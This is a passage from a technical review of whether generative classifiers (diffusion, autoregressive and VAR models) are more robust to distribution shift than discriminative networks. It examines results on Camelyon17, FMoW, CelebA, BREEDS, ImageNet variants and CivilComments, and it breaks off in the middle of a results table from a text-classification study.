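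Another comparison favours the generative classifier more. The ERM networks that Koh and colleagues tuned on in-distribution data reached 98.7% in distribution, slightly above the diffusion model's 98.3%, but scored 25 points lower at the new hospital. Their in-distribution accuracy varied by only 0.1 points between seeds, so it could not show which seeds would transfer well. Some ordinary networks reach 90% or more at the new hospital, but a developer cannot identify them beforehand. A generative classifier would be valuable here if it consistently scored in the upper part of that range.

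Part of the noise probably comes from the test set. Its patches come from only ten slides at one hospital, and errors on patches from the same slide tend to occur together. Miller and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, by building training or test sets from altered copies of a few images. OOD accuracy varied much more when the test set was built this way than when the training set was.

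Accuracy also depends on which hospital is used for testing. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. Their ERM networks averaged 84.9% on the fourth hospital, but they had an advantage there because that hospital's data was used to decide when to stop training. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the ten test slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Much of the error therefore comes from the shift between hospitals, not just from patches that are hard to classify.

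### An independent test with autoregressive image models

Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, ran new tests on both datasets and added a new kind of generative classifier. An encoder turns the image into 256 tokens from a fixed vocabulary of visual patterns, and an autoregressive model scores them under each class, the same way the text classifier scores the words of a comment.

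Words come in a natural order but patches of an image do not. Most such models read the image row by row. Sudakov and colleagues used RandAR, a model that trains on randomly ordered tokens and receives the position of each token it has to predict. To score a class, they run the image through the model in K random orders, the same ones for every class, and average the results:

log p(x|y) ≈ (1/K) × [log p(x | order 1, y) + … + log p(x | order K, y)]

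The method averages over K = 20 orders. This average is a lower bound on the true log-probability, but it classified ImageNet images more accurately than a direct estimate did (81.3% versus 76.0%). With a single order, the evidence for a class tends to come from one part of the object, while averaging over many orders spreads it over the whole shape. The method needs 20 network passes per class, compared with 250 for the diffusion classifier, and ran up to 25 times faster.

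For Camelyon17 and FMoW, they trained two sizes of each model from scratch and chose checkpoints by the same rule as Li and colleagues. The discriminative baselines were vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches, and their results are averaged over three seeds. The σ-stitching baseline replaces the usual loss with one designed to discourage shortcuts. The diffusion classifier was a diffusion transformer (DiT), whereas Li and colleagues had used a convolutional U-Net. Each cell gives the result for the smaller model first and the larger second.

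| Method | Camelyon17, ID | Camelyon17, new hospital | FMoW, ID | FMoW, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.6 / 95.4 | 58.1 / 53.8 | 31.0 / 30.4 | 13.7 / 14.0 |
| Class-balanced (RWY) | 94.5 / 95.2 | 57.8 / 54.3 | 29.1 / 27.9 | 13.9 / 13.0 |
| σ-stitching | 93.8 / 94.2 | 66.7 / 67.7 | – | – |
| Diffusion (DiT) | 99.2 / 99.5 | 58.6 / 52.5 | 57.1 / 58.4 | 28.1 / 27.4 |
| Autoregressive, row by row | 99.0 / 99.6 | 64.7 / 50.1 | 42.3 / 34.6 | 20.5 / 18.9 |
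| Autoregressive, random orders | 99.2 / 99.6 | 78.3 / 76.3 | 56.3 / 56.7 | 27.6 / 27.3 |

On Camelyon17 the diffusion classifier lost its advantage, doing no better than ERM at the new hospital. The larger version was close to guessing there, despite an in-distribution accuracy above 99%. The random-order model scored about 20 points higher than ERM at both sizes, but its best result, 78.3%, only equals the ResNet ERM baseline of Li and colleagues. Three generative classifiers with nearly identical in-distribution accuracy thus range from 50% to 78% at the new hospital, so being generative does not by itself determine the result on this dataset. The two teams' diffusion classifiers differ in design, data augmentation and length of training, and Sudakov and colleagues do not report variation across seeds, so the reason their results differ is unknown. Li and colleagues' result also depends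 on the size of the diffusion model and the choice of image encoder.

The generative classifiers held up better on FMoW, where the diffusion and random-order models both doubled ERM's accuracy in the worst region. But the ViT baselines are weak, reaching about 31% in distribution. The ResNet of Li and colleagues reached 51.1% in distribution and 27.5% in the worst region, and the new generative models have about the same worst-region accuracy. In the 2026 results, worst-region accuracy also rises steadily with in-distribution accuracy, from ERM through the row-by-row model to the two best generative models, which is consistent with all of them lying near one line.

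Sudakov and colleagues did not test Waterbirds, but they did test CelebA and independently replicated the gain there. Their diffusion classifiers reached a worst-group accuracy of about 60% at both sizes, compared with 34.2% and 35.9% for ERM. Class-balanced training, which had nearly matched the generative classifier in the earlier comparison, reached only 42.6% and 45.3%.

### Unseen subclasses: Living-17 and Entity-30

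Li and colleagues also tested Living-17 and Entity-30, two datasets that Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) built from ImageNet in *BREEDS*. Each label is a broad class, such as "bear" or "fruit", made up of several ImageNet classes. Living-17 has 17 broad classes of living things with four subclasses each, and Entity-30 has 30 broad classes of all kinds with eight subclasses each. Within each broad class, a random split puts some subclasses in the training set and the others in the test set. A network might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognise Dalmatians. Santurkar and colleagues call this a subpopulation shift, but by the WILDS definitions it is closer to a domain shift, since the test subclasses never occur in training.

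"BREEDS: Benchmarks for Subpopulation Shift" tested whether the task makes sense to people. Annotators saw training images from two unnamed broad classes and then sorted test images into the two groups. On both datasets, the difference between their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar subclasses was within the margin of error. Standard networks lost more than 30 points of accuracy in most cases across the BREEDS tasks. Retraining only the last layer on images of the new subclasses recovered part of the loss, whereas it recovered most of the loss for pretrained networks on Waterbirds. This suggests that networks trained on a few subclasses lack some of the features needed to recognize the others.

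Li and colleagues trained diffusion classifiers from scratch on both datasets and report the results as scatter plots, without a table. At a given in-distribution accuracy, the generative classifiers were more accurate on the unseen subclasses, and this effect was much stronger on Entity-30 than on Living-17. The discriminative baselines come from the original BREEDS experiments, which covered various architectures, data augmentations and adversarial training (training on inputs altered to fool the network). These baselines are varied, but Li and colleagues did not tune them under their own protocol, so the comparison is looser than on the five main benchmarks. The effect may be stronger on Entity-30 because it has more classes and more varied subclasses, but no experiment isolates the reason.

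### ImageNet models on other collections

Li and colleagues (2023) found the first sign of effective robustness in a diffusion classifier two years before the benchmark study. They compared a diffusion transformer trained only on ImageNet with discriminative networks trained on the same images, using three shifted test sets. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs gathered by repeating ImageNet's collection process. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies. ObjectNet shows objects from unusual viewpoints.

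| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 63.2 | 36.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.7 | 4.7 | 65.5 | 39.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | 80.4 | 16.7 | 67.5 | 36.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.2 | 20.8 | 69.6 | 39.9 |
| Diffusion, 512-pixel images | 79.1 | 30.2 | 66.7 | 33.9 |

The diffusion classifier scored higher than its ImageNet accuracy would predict only on ImageNet-A, where Li and colleagues (2023) put its effective robustness at 15 to 25 points. A version for 256-pixel images, with 77.5% accuracy on ImageNet, scored 20.0% on ImageNet-A, still far above ResNet-101. On ImageNetV2, the diffusion classifier scored 66.7%, close to the 66.5% that a straight line between ResNet-101 and ViT-L/16 predicts at its ImageNet accuracy. On ObjectNet, it scored below even ResNet-50, which has lower ImageNet accuracy.

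The one success is harder to interpret because ImageNet-A consists of images that a discriminative network misclassified, which gives an advantage to a model that makes different mistakes. Li and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. The theory of Miller and colleagues also predicts no simple linear trend in accuracy for this kind of shift, because the test images were picked with knowledge of a particular classifier. The trend among ordinary networks bends at the accuracy of the ResNet-50 used to select the images.

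Sudakov and colleagues extended the comparison to ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions such as paintings, ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches, and ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as random noise. The strongest discriminative baseline was DINOv2, which learns features from images without labels and then trains a simple classifier on top. They trained DINOv2 on ImageNet alone to match the other models.

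| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Gaussian noise | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 77.7 | 39.3 | 27.8 | 39.1 | 4.7 |
| ViT-L | 80.3 | 40.9 | – | 62.0 | 16.6 |
| DINOv2-XL | 82.7 | 48.6 | 35.4 | 50.0 | 34.5 |
| Diffusion (DiT-XL) | 77.2 | 40.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 15.3 |
| Autoregressive, random orders (XL) | 81.3 | 53.0 | 45.9 | 65.2 | 23.3 |

The random-order classifier has the best results on renditions, sketches and noise, and it beats DINOv2 on sketches by more than ten points. DINOv2 is more accurate on ordinary ImageNet images, and it leads by 11 points on ImageNet-A and by 5.8 on ObjectNet (45.5% against 39.7%).

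The diffusion model and ResNet-101 have similar ImageNet accuracy, but the diffusion model is about nine points better on sketches and eleven on noisy images. It is only one point better on renditions. Its advantage on noisy images is unsurprising because it was trained to remove noise. Sudakov and colleagues did not fit trend lines to these results. They used 2,000 images each for ImageNet, sketches and noise, so differences of a point or two on those sets are unreliable.

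### Which of these shifts have a known shortcut

Camelyon17 comes closest to having a known spurious feature, because researchers have identified staining as the main difference between hospitals. Li and colleagues suggest that classifiers may rely on artefacts of staining or sample collection. But Koh and colleagues balanced the training set so that each hospital contributes equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. A patch's hospital therefore gives no information about its label, unlike the background in Waterbirds. A shortcut could still exist at the level of single slides, which are not balanced. Alternatively, stain differences may make real signs of tumour look unfamiliar to the network. A generative classifier that did better at a new hospital might be avoiding a shortcut or might just tolerate colour changes better.

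FMoW's years and regions are known, but nobody has identified its misleading features. The later images differ in many ways at once, and shortcuts are not needed to explain the gain on the ordinary trend line. BREEDS has no planted shortcut, because the training subclasses are chosen at random. A network may learn traits that are common among those subclasses, but the traits are unknown, so the gain on Entity-30 cannot be traced to avoiding them.

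For renditions and sketches, at least, the results may reflect a difference in how models use texture and shape. Earlier work cited by Sudakov and colleagues found that discriminative networks tend to rely on texture, while generative classifiers rely more on shape, which drawings preserve. Li and colleagues (2025) caution that the preference for shape may come from pretraining on extra data or from the noise used in diffusion training. The sketch results fit the texture explanation, since every model in that comparison trained on ImageNet alone and the autoregressive classifier, which has no denoising objective, did best. The diffusion model's one-point advantage over ResNet-101 on renditions fits it less well.

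## Do size, pretraining or class balance explain the image results?

The diffusion classifier in Li et al. (2025) differs from the ResNets it beat in more than its training objective. It has about fifteen times as many parameters as a ResNet-50, works on images that a pretrained encoder has already compressed, and may use a different decision threshold. Each of these differences could explain part of the lead independently of modelling p(x|y), and Li and colleagues tested some of them much more thoroughly than others.

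### Model size

Li and colleagues repeated their sweep of learning rates and weight decay for each ResNet, with sizes ranging from 26 million to about 60 million parameters. On Waterbirds and Camelyon17, the larger networks did no better. On FMoW, increasing the depth from 50 to 101 layers helped, but a further increase to 152 did not. Li and colleagues conclude with confidence that size does not explain the generative classifier's robustness.

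The sweep stops far short of the diffusion model's 395 million parameters, so the conclusion depends on extrapolation. On Waterbirds the extrapolation seems safe, because a ResNet gained nothing between 26 and 60 million parameters and would have to gain 47 points in the worst group above that to catch up. *Generative vs Discriminative* treats model size as a known confound in studies of shortcuts, but the work it cites found that excess parameters make a discriminative network rely more on spurious features, which would widen the gap. FMoW is less clear, because one increase in size did help there and the generative classifier leads the best baseline by only four points.

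Making the generative model larger had mixed effects. On FMoW, larger diffusion models were significantly better both in and out of distribution. On Camelyon17, a smaller model did significantly better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times as large. The larger model may have learned the peculiarities of individual slides, since Camelyon17's patches come from a small number of slides at three hospitals. This is more likely than Li and colleagues' explanation, overfitting to limited data, because Camelyon17 has about four times as many training images as FMoW. Sudakov and colleagues also found that the larger version of each of their generative classifiers did worse than the smaller one at Camelyon17's new hospital. On FMoW, their larger models were no better in the worst region.

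Parameter counts are also a poor way to compare the two kinds of classifier. A ResNet on Waterbirds has to produce one yes-or-no answer per image, while the diffusion model has to predict 4,096 noise values. A diffusion model cut down to 26 million parameters might classify badly because it models the images badly, and that result would be weak evidence about the objective. A better control would keep the network and its inputs the same and change only what it learns to predict. For images, this could mean training the diffusion model's own network to output the label from the same compressed images. Li and colleagues ran this kind of control only for text, where they matched architecture and parameter count exactly.

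Later image studies come closer to such a control. Sudakov and colleagues compared vision transformers with diffusion transformers, which are more alike than a ResNet and a U-Net, and the generative classifier kept a large lead on CelebA at both sizes. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2026), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, compared several families of generative classifier in what they describe as a well-controlled setup. Their own classifier uses visual autoregressive modelling (VAR), which represents an image as a series of token maps and predicts each map from the coarser ones. It did not show as much robustness to shift as earlier work had reported for diffusion, which suggests that the generative objective is not enough by itself to produce that robustness.

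### The pretrained image encoder

The diffusion model works on images compressed by a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The VAE's developers trained it on other images, so the complete classifier, unlike the ResNets, benefits from outside data.

To test whether this matters, Li and colleagues replaced the VAE with principal component analysis (PCA), a classical method that finds the directions along which data vary most.

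1. Cut each image into 1,024 patches of 8 by 8 pixels, each described by 192 numbers.
2. Find the four directions along which the patches of that training set vary most, and keep only each patch's position along them.
3. Rescale the four values so that they vary by about the same amount.
4. Train a new diffusion model on the result.

The output has the same size as the VAE's, and no outside data enters. The table gives accuracy in percent.

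| Encoder | Waterbirds, ID | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, ID | CelebA, worst group | Camelyon17, ID | Camelyon17, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained VAE | 96.8 | 79.4 | 91.2 | 69.4 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| PCA on the training set | 93.8 | 61.7 | 91.3 | 71.1 | 98.7 | 93.8 |

Li and colleagues note that PCA did better on two of the three datasets, and conclude that the pretrained encoder has no significant effect in either direction. But PCA's 1.7-point advantage on CelebA amounts to about three photographs, if blond men are as rare in the test set as in the training set. Its three-point advantage on Camelyon17 is less than half the 6.4-point standard deviation between seeds that Koh and colleagues measured for ordinary networks. On Waterbirds, PCA did 17.7 points worse, while Yang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 4.7 points between seeds for ordinary networks.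 The only large difference therefore favours the pretrained encoder, and it occurs on the dataset with the fewest training images, where outside data should help most. Li and colleagues' conclusion is reasonable for CelebA and Camelyon17 but not for Waterbirds.

The encoder still doesn't account for most of the Waterbirds result. With PCA, the generative classifier beats the ERM ResNet by 29.5 points in the worst group, compared with 47.2 points with the VAE. It also beats the 53.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached by training from scratch with group labels. The 17.7-point drop may not all come from losing outside data. PCA is also a cruder compressor, which treats every patch separately and keeps only four linear summaries of it, so it may discard the fine detail that distinguishes a gull from a land bird. A VAE trained only on Waterbirds images would separate the two causes, though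 4,795 images may be too few to train a good one. Training ResNets on the VAE's output would show whether the encoder helps classifiers in general. Li and colleagues don't report either experiment.

Li and colleagues place the generative classifier on the Waterbirds trend line, but the PCA result, from a single run, suggests that it may lie above the line. With the VAE, its height above the line depended on a long extrapolation. With PCA, its in-distribution accuracy is only three points above that of the class-balanced ResNet, the best discriminative method in the comparison, yet its worst-group accuracy is about 30 points higher.

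Chen and colleagues show another way an encoder can affect a generative classifier. When they added slight noise to the compressed form of an image, the reconstructed image looked almost the same, but 69% of its tokens had changed and the estimated likelihood changed noticeably. Averaging over several noisy copies improved accuracy. A diffusion model works on continuous values and does not have this exact problem, but the encoder still partly determines which differences between images the classifier can measure.

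### Pretraining the baseline

Li and colleagues ran the opposite test, giving the discriminative classifier the outside data. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs, fine-tuned it on CelebA, and compared it with the generative classifier trained from scratch. They call this comparison unfair because the ResNet has seen far more images and because each ImageNet label, a choice among 1,000 classes, carries about ten bits of information, while a label of blond or not blond carries at most one bit. The ImageNet task also contains little that would tie hair colour to gender.

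Pretraining improved the ResNet but closed little of the gap in effective robustness. Li and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. They ran it on one dataset with one architecture, show the results only as a scatter plot, and do not mention combining pretraining with class balancing.

The choice of dataset matters because pretraining helps ordinary networks much more on Waterbirds. The same test there would probably have removed most of the generative classifier's lead without changing the training objective.

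Even on CelebA, the pretrained ResNet does worse than the generative classifier only when it is trained in the ordinary way. Yang and colleagues drew training examples equally from both classes, without using group labels, and a pretrained network reached 74.1% accuracy in the worst group (standard deviation 2.2 points over three seeds), 4.7 points above the generative classifier. A fair comparison of pretrained models would also start the generative classifier from pretrained weights, such as those of a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, which Li and colleagues did not try. Their test does show that the generative classifier is not above the CelebA trend line merely because it was compared with networks that had too little data to learn good features.

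### The class prior and the decision threshold

Class balance could produce part of the gain without any difference in what the models learned. For two classes, Bayes' rule in log-odds form is

log [p(1|x) / p(0|x)] = log [p(x|1) / p(x|0)] + log [p(1) / p(0)]

The first term on the right depends on the image, and the second is a constant set by the class prior. The classifier predicts class 1 when their sum is positive, so changing the prior only moves the threshold. Suppose class 1 makes up 10% of the training data. Under the empirical prior, which matches the training proportions, the constant is ln(0.1/0.9) = −ln 9, or about −2.2. The classifier then predicts class 1 only if the image is more than nine times as probable under class 1 as under class 0. Under equal priors the constant is zero, and the image only has to be more probable under class 1.

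The table below uses invented numbers to show how this can affect accuracy. Each group's scores (the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the rare class) are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.

| Group | Share of data | Mean score | Accuracy, empirical prior | Accuracy, equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare class, shortcut helps | 9% | +4.0 | 81.6% | 97.7% |
| Rare class, shortcut misleads | 1% | +1.5 | 36.4% | 77.3% |
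| Common class, shortcut helps | 45% | −4.0 | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| Common class, shortcut misleads | 45% | −2.5 | 99.1% | 89.4% |
| All images | 100% | | 97.2% | 93.8% |

Worst-group accuracy rises by 41 points, although every image has the same score as before. Average accuracy falls by 3.4 points because the classifier mistakes more common-class images for rare-class ones.

CelebA has the same structure. About 15% of its people are blond, so the empirical prior adds ln(15/85), or about −1.7, to the log-odds of "blond". About 6% of blond people in the training set are men, compared with about 48% of non-blond people, so a model that reproduced these proportions would treat a male face as evidence of about 8.5 to one against blond hair, which adds another −2.1. If gender and the appearance of the hair are otherwise independent, the hair must supply evidence of about 48 to one for the classifier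 to label a man blond under the empirical prior, but only 8.5 to one under equal priors. Nearly half of the handicap for blond men, measured in log-odds, therefore comes from the prior, and the rest comes from the gender shortcut.

Experiments with networks also indicate that the final decision stage matters most on such data. Yang and colleagues split each network into its feature extractor and its last layer and balanced the training data for one part at a time. Balancing the data for the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points on datasets dominated by a spurious correlation and 11.9 points on those dominated by class imbalance. Balancing it for the feature extractor changed accuracy by −0.3 and −0.2 points, respectively. Retraining the last layer can also change how much weight each feature gets, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of the threshold.

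On CelebA, class-balanced training raised the ResNet's worst-group accuracy by 18.4 points, from 50.5% to 68.9%, nearly matching the generative classifier's 18.9-point lead over the ERM ResNet. If the generative classifier used equal class priors, it had an adjustment that ERM lacked and that class-balanced training approximates. Nearly all of its lead over ERM could then come from the decision threshold.

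Li and colleagues leave it unclear which prior their generative classifier used, but the image results most likely used equal priors. Their general procedure multiplies p(x|y) by p(y), which allows either prior. Their descriptions of the diffusion and text classifiers omit p(y) and choose the class with the highest p(x|y), or equivalently the lowest denoising error. Taken literally, this means equal priors. Chen and colleagues support this reading by calling a uniform prior a common assumption for generative classifiers.

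If Li and colleagues did use the empirical prior, the CelebA result would be more impressive, because the generative classifier would have matched the class-balanced ResNet despite a threshold biased against predicting blond hair. But it is unclear how much the prior would affect a diffusion classifier. Its score is an approximate log-probability that weights all noise strengths equally, so it may not be on the same scale as a log-odds of 1.7. The prior hardly matters if the typical gap between the two classes' scores is in the hundreds, but it dominates if the gap is around one. Li and colleagues could have resolved this by varying the threshold of every classifier, including the ResNets, and comparing the best worst-group accuracy each one reached, but they report no such sweep.

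The CelebA row is also harder to interpret because class balancing raised the ResNet's in-distribution accuracy from 92.4% to 94.1%. Moving a threshold away from the training proportions should normally lower plain accuracy, as it does in the invented example. Balanced training may have improved the features. Alternatively, the in-distribution column may report class-balanced accuracy, which Li and colleagues used for model selection and which rises from 88.3% to 94.6% in the invented example. They label the column only as in-distribution accuracy.

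The prior cannot explain the results on the other image benchmarks. Tumour and normal patches are equally common in Camelyon17, so both priors give the same threshold. On Waterbirds, about 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so the shift is about 1.2 in log-odds, but the ResNet scored 31.6% with class-balanced training, no better than with ERM. Balancing the 62 classes of FMoW made the ResNet worse both in and out of distribution. In the CelebA tests of Sudakov and colleagues, class balancing raised a vision transformer by only eight or nine points, and the diffusion classifier stayed about 15 points or more ahead. The threshold is therefore a serious rival explanation only for one other study's CelebA results, and the tests of Sudakov and colleagues weaken it there.

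### Checkpoints from a single run

In the scatter plots that Li and colleagues use to argue for effective robustness, each ResNet point is a separate training run, but the diffusion points are all checkpoints of one run. Several diffusion points above the trend line therefore amount to only one independent observation.

The two kinds of points also measure different things. Miller and colleagues found on FMoW that changing the training time moves an ordinary network along the line but not off it. If this holds elsewhere, an early diffusion checkpoint is a fair substitute for a less accurate model. It may not hold on CelebA, where the diffusion model's treatment of blond men seems to have changed during training. Plotting checkpoints from a few ResNet runs beside the diffusion checkpoints would have compared like with like. This objection does not apply to CivilComments, where Li and colleagues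 trained a family of text models with different settings.

Relying on a single run matters less when the effect is large. The 47-point lead on Waterbirds is ten times the 4.7-point standard deviation that Yang and colleagues found between seeds, so a lucky seed is not a plausible explanation. On Camelyon17, the encoder test happens to serve as a second run, and both diffusion models scored above 90% at the new hospital, which makes luck less likely. But the drop with a larger model shows that the result is sensitive to design choices whose effects in-distribution accuracy does not show.

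### A training signal that does not fade

None of these accounts explains all of the image results, so the one Li and colleagues prefer is worth testing separately. They argue that a network trained discriminatively stops learning about the core feature once the shortcut works, while one trained generatively keeps learning about it.

The first half of the argument follows from the loss. When a network gives probability p to the correct label, the loss is −ln p, and its slope with respect to the network's log-odds has size 1 − p. Suppose a Waterbirds network predicts from the background alone, using the 19-to-one odds seen in training. Then p is 0.95 on a majority image and 0.05 on a minority image, so the slope is 19 times as large on the minority image (0.95 against 0.05). If the network then memorises the few minority images, their slopes also fall towards zero, leaving little gradient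 from any training image for learning about birds.

A diffusion model's loss, by contrast, is its error in predicting the noise added to an image, and no network can recover that noise exactly. Every image therefore keeps producing an error, even when the background reveals its class.

Li and colleagues measured the effect on CivilComments, with toxic comments that mention Black people as the minority group. They computed each training example's gradient norm, which measures how strongly the example pushes on the model's parameters. They averaged the norms within the majority and minority groups, then divided by the majority average at the fifth pass through the data to plot models with different loss scales together. In the discriminative model, the majority gradient vanished quickly, and the minority gradient started high and then decayed. In the generative classifier, the two groups had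 very similar norms throughout training, and the norms rose slightly.

The measurement supports the first half of the argument better than the second. A large gradient shows that the model is still changing, but not that it is learning anything about the class. A text model can always raise the probability of a particular comment by fitting its spelling or topic, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this keeps the gradient for a single example from ever going to zero. The curves would therefore be flat even for a generative classifier that had learned nothing about toxicity. The gradients for individual examples can also stay large while pointing in directions that cancel, leaving the average update close to zero. The measurement was also made on text, while the largest gains are on images, and nobody has reported the same plot for Waterbirds.

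Information theory gives a reason for caution about the second half. Knowing the label can raise the average log-likelihood of an image by at most the entropy of the label, which is ln 2, or about 0.69, for two equally common classes and about 0.42 for CelebA's 15/85 split. The total log-likelihood covers 4,096 numbers per image, so although the training signal never fades, very little of it concerns the class. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on normalizing flows, another type of generative model, which found that training for likelihood can leave class information underused. They suggest this as a possible reason for the modest accuracy of plain VAR classifiers. They fine-tuned the model to make each image more probable under its true label and less probable under a wrong one, compared with a frozen copy of the original. This improved accuracy, so the ordinary generative objective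 had left usable class information unlearned.

A text experiment by Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A model trained to predict the comment first and its label afterwards also received a persistent signal from every word, but it did no better than a purely discriminative model. If the persistent signal were the whole explanation, this model should have improved too. The label seems to need to come first, so that the model has to learn how the inputs of each class differ. This does not rule out the fading-signal account, since a persistent gradient may be necessary without being sufficient.

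### Inspecting generated samples

A generative classifier can also produce images of each class, so researchers can inspect these samples for features that the model has learned to associate. On CelebA, Li and colleagues took the late appearance of a blond man in the samples as evidence that the model had weakened the link between hair color and gender.

A single picture shows that the model can combine blond hair with a male face, but not how often it does so. About 6% of the blond people in CelebA are men, so a model that had learned the distribution perfectly would draw a man in about one of every 17 samples of the blond class. For such a model, a male face would still be 8.5-to-one evidence against the blond class. An audit could draw some thousands of samples per class, count the men, and compare their proportion in the blond class with 6%. A higher proportion would mean that the model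 had weakened the correlation beyond what the data justify, which would help the worst group, and a lower one would mean that it had exaggerated the shortcut.

Samples can also mislead by leaving a feature out. Li and colleagues give a neat construction. Take any generative classifier p(x|y) and mix it with an unrelated distribution q(x) that ignores the class:

p̃(x|y) = λ p(x|y) + (1 − λ) q(x)

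For a given image, the q term is the same under every class, so the class with the highest p(x|y) also has the highest p̃(x|y), and under equal priors the two classifiers agree on every image. But with λ = 0.01, 99% of the samples come from q and may look nothing like faces. This is how the early CelebA model could classify well while generating poor images. If a feature appears in the samples, the model has learned it, but the model may also have learned features that don't appear.

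Chen and colleagues inspect the classifier more directly, using the image to be classified. Because a VAR model assigns an exact probability to each token, they can compute how much the class label changes each token's probability and display the result as a map over the image. On Waterbirds, such a map would show whether the evidence for "waterbird" lies in the bird or in the water. For a minority image, this is close to what worst-group accuracy is meant to measure, and it does not require group labels.

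## Text classification: two studies that disagree

CivilComments is the only text dataset among the five benchmarks, and two teams have published opposite results on it. Li and colleagues found that the generative classifier had the highest worst-group accuracy of the methods they compared. *Generative vs Discriminative*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper from a team at Amazon, reports that the generative classifier came last or tied for last at every model size.

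### Higher worst-group accuracy, lower average accuracy

Li and colleagues used an autoregressive model with 42 million parameters, in the style of Llama, Meta's family of language models. Their discriminative baselines used a 67-million-parameter encoder, a network that processes the whole comment in both directions before predicting the label. The encoder had the architecture of DistilBERT, a compact version of Google's BERT. As on the image benchmarks, all the models started from random weights. The figures are percentages.

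| Method | ID accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.6 | 53.3 |
| Learning from Failure | 87.9 | 49.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 89.2 | 55.6 |
| Class-balanced (RWY/DFR) | 90.1 | 58.1 |
| Generative (autoregressive) | 79.8 | 61.4 |

In the worst group, the generative classifier is 8.1 points more accurate than ERM and 3.3 points more accurate than class-balanced training. The 3.3-point lead could be due to chance, since the worst-group accuracy of a pretrained DistilBERT that Koh and colleagues trained with ERM had a standard deviation of 3.6 points across five seeds. The loss in average accuracy, more than ten points, is far too large to be due to chance.

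An average of 79.8% is low for this dataset. About 88.6% of the test comments are non-toxic (a figure inferred from two failed models in the Amazon study, described below), so labelling every comment non-toxic would beat the generative classifier by almost nine points on average, though with a worst-group accuracy of zero. The in-distribution column is almost certainly plain accuracy on this dataset. If it were class-balanced, ERM's 90.6% would mean that the network correctly identified at least 81% of toxic comments, which the pretrained, class-weighted models of Koh and colleagues did not do for any of the eight identities.

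For a website that moderates comments, the low average accuracy means many false alarms. Out of 1,000 comments, about 114 are toxic, and the generative classifier gets 202 wrong. If it catches at least 61.4% of toxic comments, its worst-group score, then it misses at most 44, and at least 158 of its errors are harmless comments flagged as toxic. ERM makes 94 errors in total.

Pretrained networks do better on both measures. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT on CivilComments, drawing toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, and it reached 89.8% accuracy on average and 69.2% in the worst group. The same network trained with ERM scored 92.2% and 56.0%, so balancing the classes lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 13.2. Because DistilBERT was pretrained on outside text, these results are little evidence of which objective lets a model learn more from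 the same data.

That trade-off also weakens Li and colleagues' claim of effective robustness on CivilComments. Class balancing lowers an ordinary network's average accuracy and raises its worst-group accuracy, moving it in the same direction as their generative classifier. On a dataset where one class is eight times as common as the other, a model can rise above the line by flagging more comments, without learning anything new about toxicity.

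### Moving the class token

In their best-controlled comparison of the two objectives, Li and colleagues kept the autoregressive architecture and the number of parameters fixed and changed only what the model learned to predict. The class token goes before the comment for p(x|y) and after it for p(y|x). The pseudo-generative version also learns to predict the words before the class token, which adds p(x).

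| Training objective | ID accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| p(y\|x) | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| p(x) and p(y\|x) | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| p(x\|y) | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The second row tests whether modelling text teaches a network better features in general, as pretraining does. Adding p(x) changed neither score by more than 0.3 points, and Li and colleagues reject the hypothesis. Placing the token first raised worst-group accuracy by about 26 points and lowered average accuracy by about 12.

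The design rules out architecture and size as explanations for the gap, but two problems remain. One is that the discriminative version is a weak baseline. Its worst-group accuracy is 35.7%, which is 17.6 points below the ordinary encoder's, although its average accuracy is slightly higher. A developer would more realistically compare the generative model with the encoder, which would shrink the gap from 26 points to 8.

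The other problem is that moving the label token probably changes the class prior as well as the objective. A model that predicts the label after the text learns how common each label is, so it starts from odds of about 7.8 to one against "toxic". The generative version probably uses equal priors, in which case the table compares two objectives at different decision thresholds. Training the label-last model on balanced classes would have separated the two effects, but Li and colleagues report class balancing only for the encoder. Balancing raised the encoder's worst-group accuracy by 4.8 points, much less than the 13.2 points that Koh and colleagues gained with pretrained weights. The prior might therefore explain anywhere from a small part to most of the 26 points.

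### The Amazon study

The Amazon team compared four kinds of classifier on CivilComments:

- BERT is a discriminative encoder.
- The generative classifier is GPT-2, OpenAI's autoregressive language model, with the label in front of the text.
- The pseudo-generative GPT-2 has the label after the text.
- The pseudo-generative masked model learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. In training, the label is always one of the hidden words, and at test time it is the only one.

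The team trained each kind from scratch in three sizes and also fine-tuned standard pretrained weights. Each cell lists average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

| Classifier | Small (3.3M parameters) | Medium (30.3M) | Large (120.4M) | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.6 / 38.1 | 91.7 / 43.3 | 91.9 / 42.2 | 93.0 / 44.8 |
| Generative GPT-2 | 88.6 / 0.0 | 89.7 / 27.1 | 90.0 / 36.7 | 88.3 / 32.8 |
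| Pseudo-generative GPT-2 | 89.3 / 3.8 | 91.6 / 52.9 | 92.1 / 54.0 | 92.5 / 40.6 |
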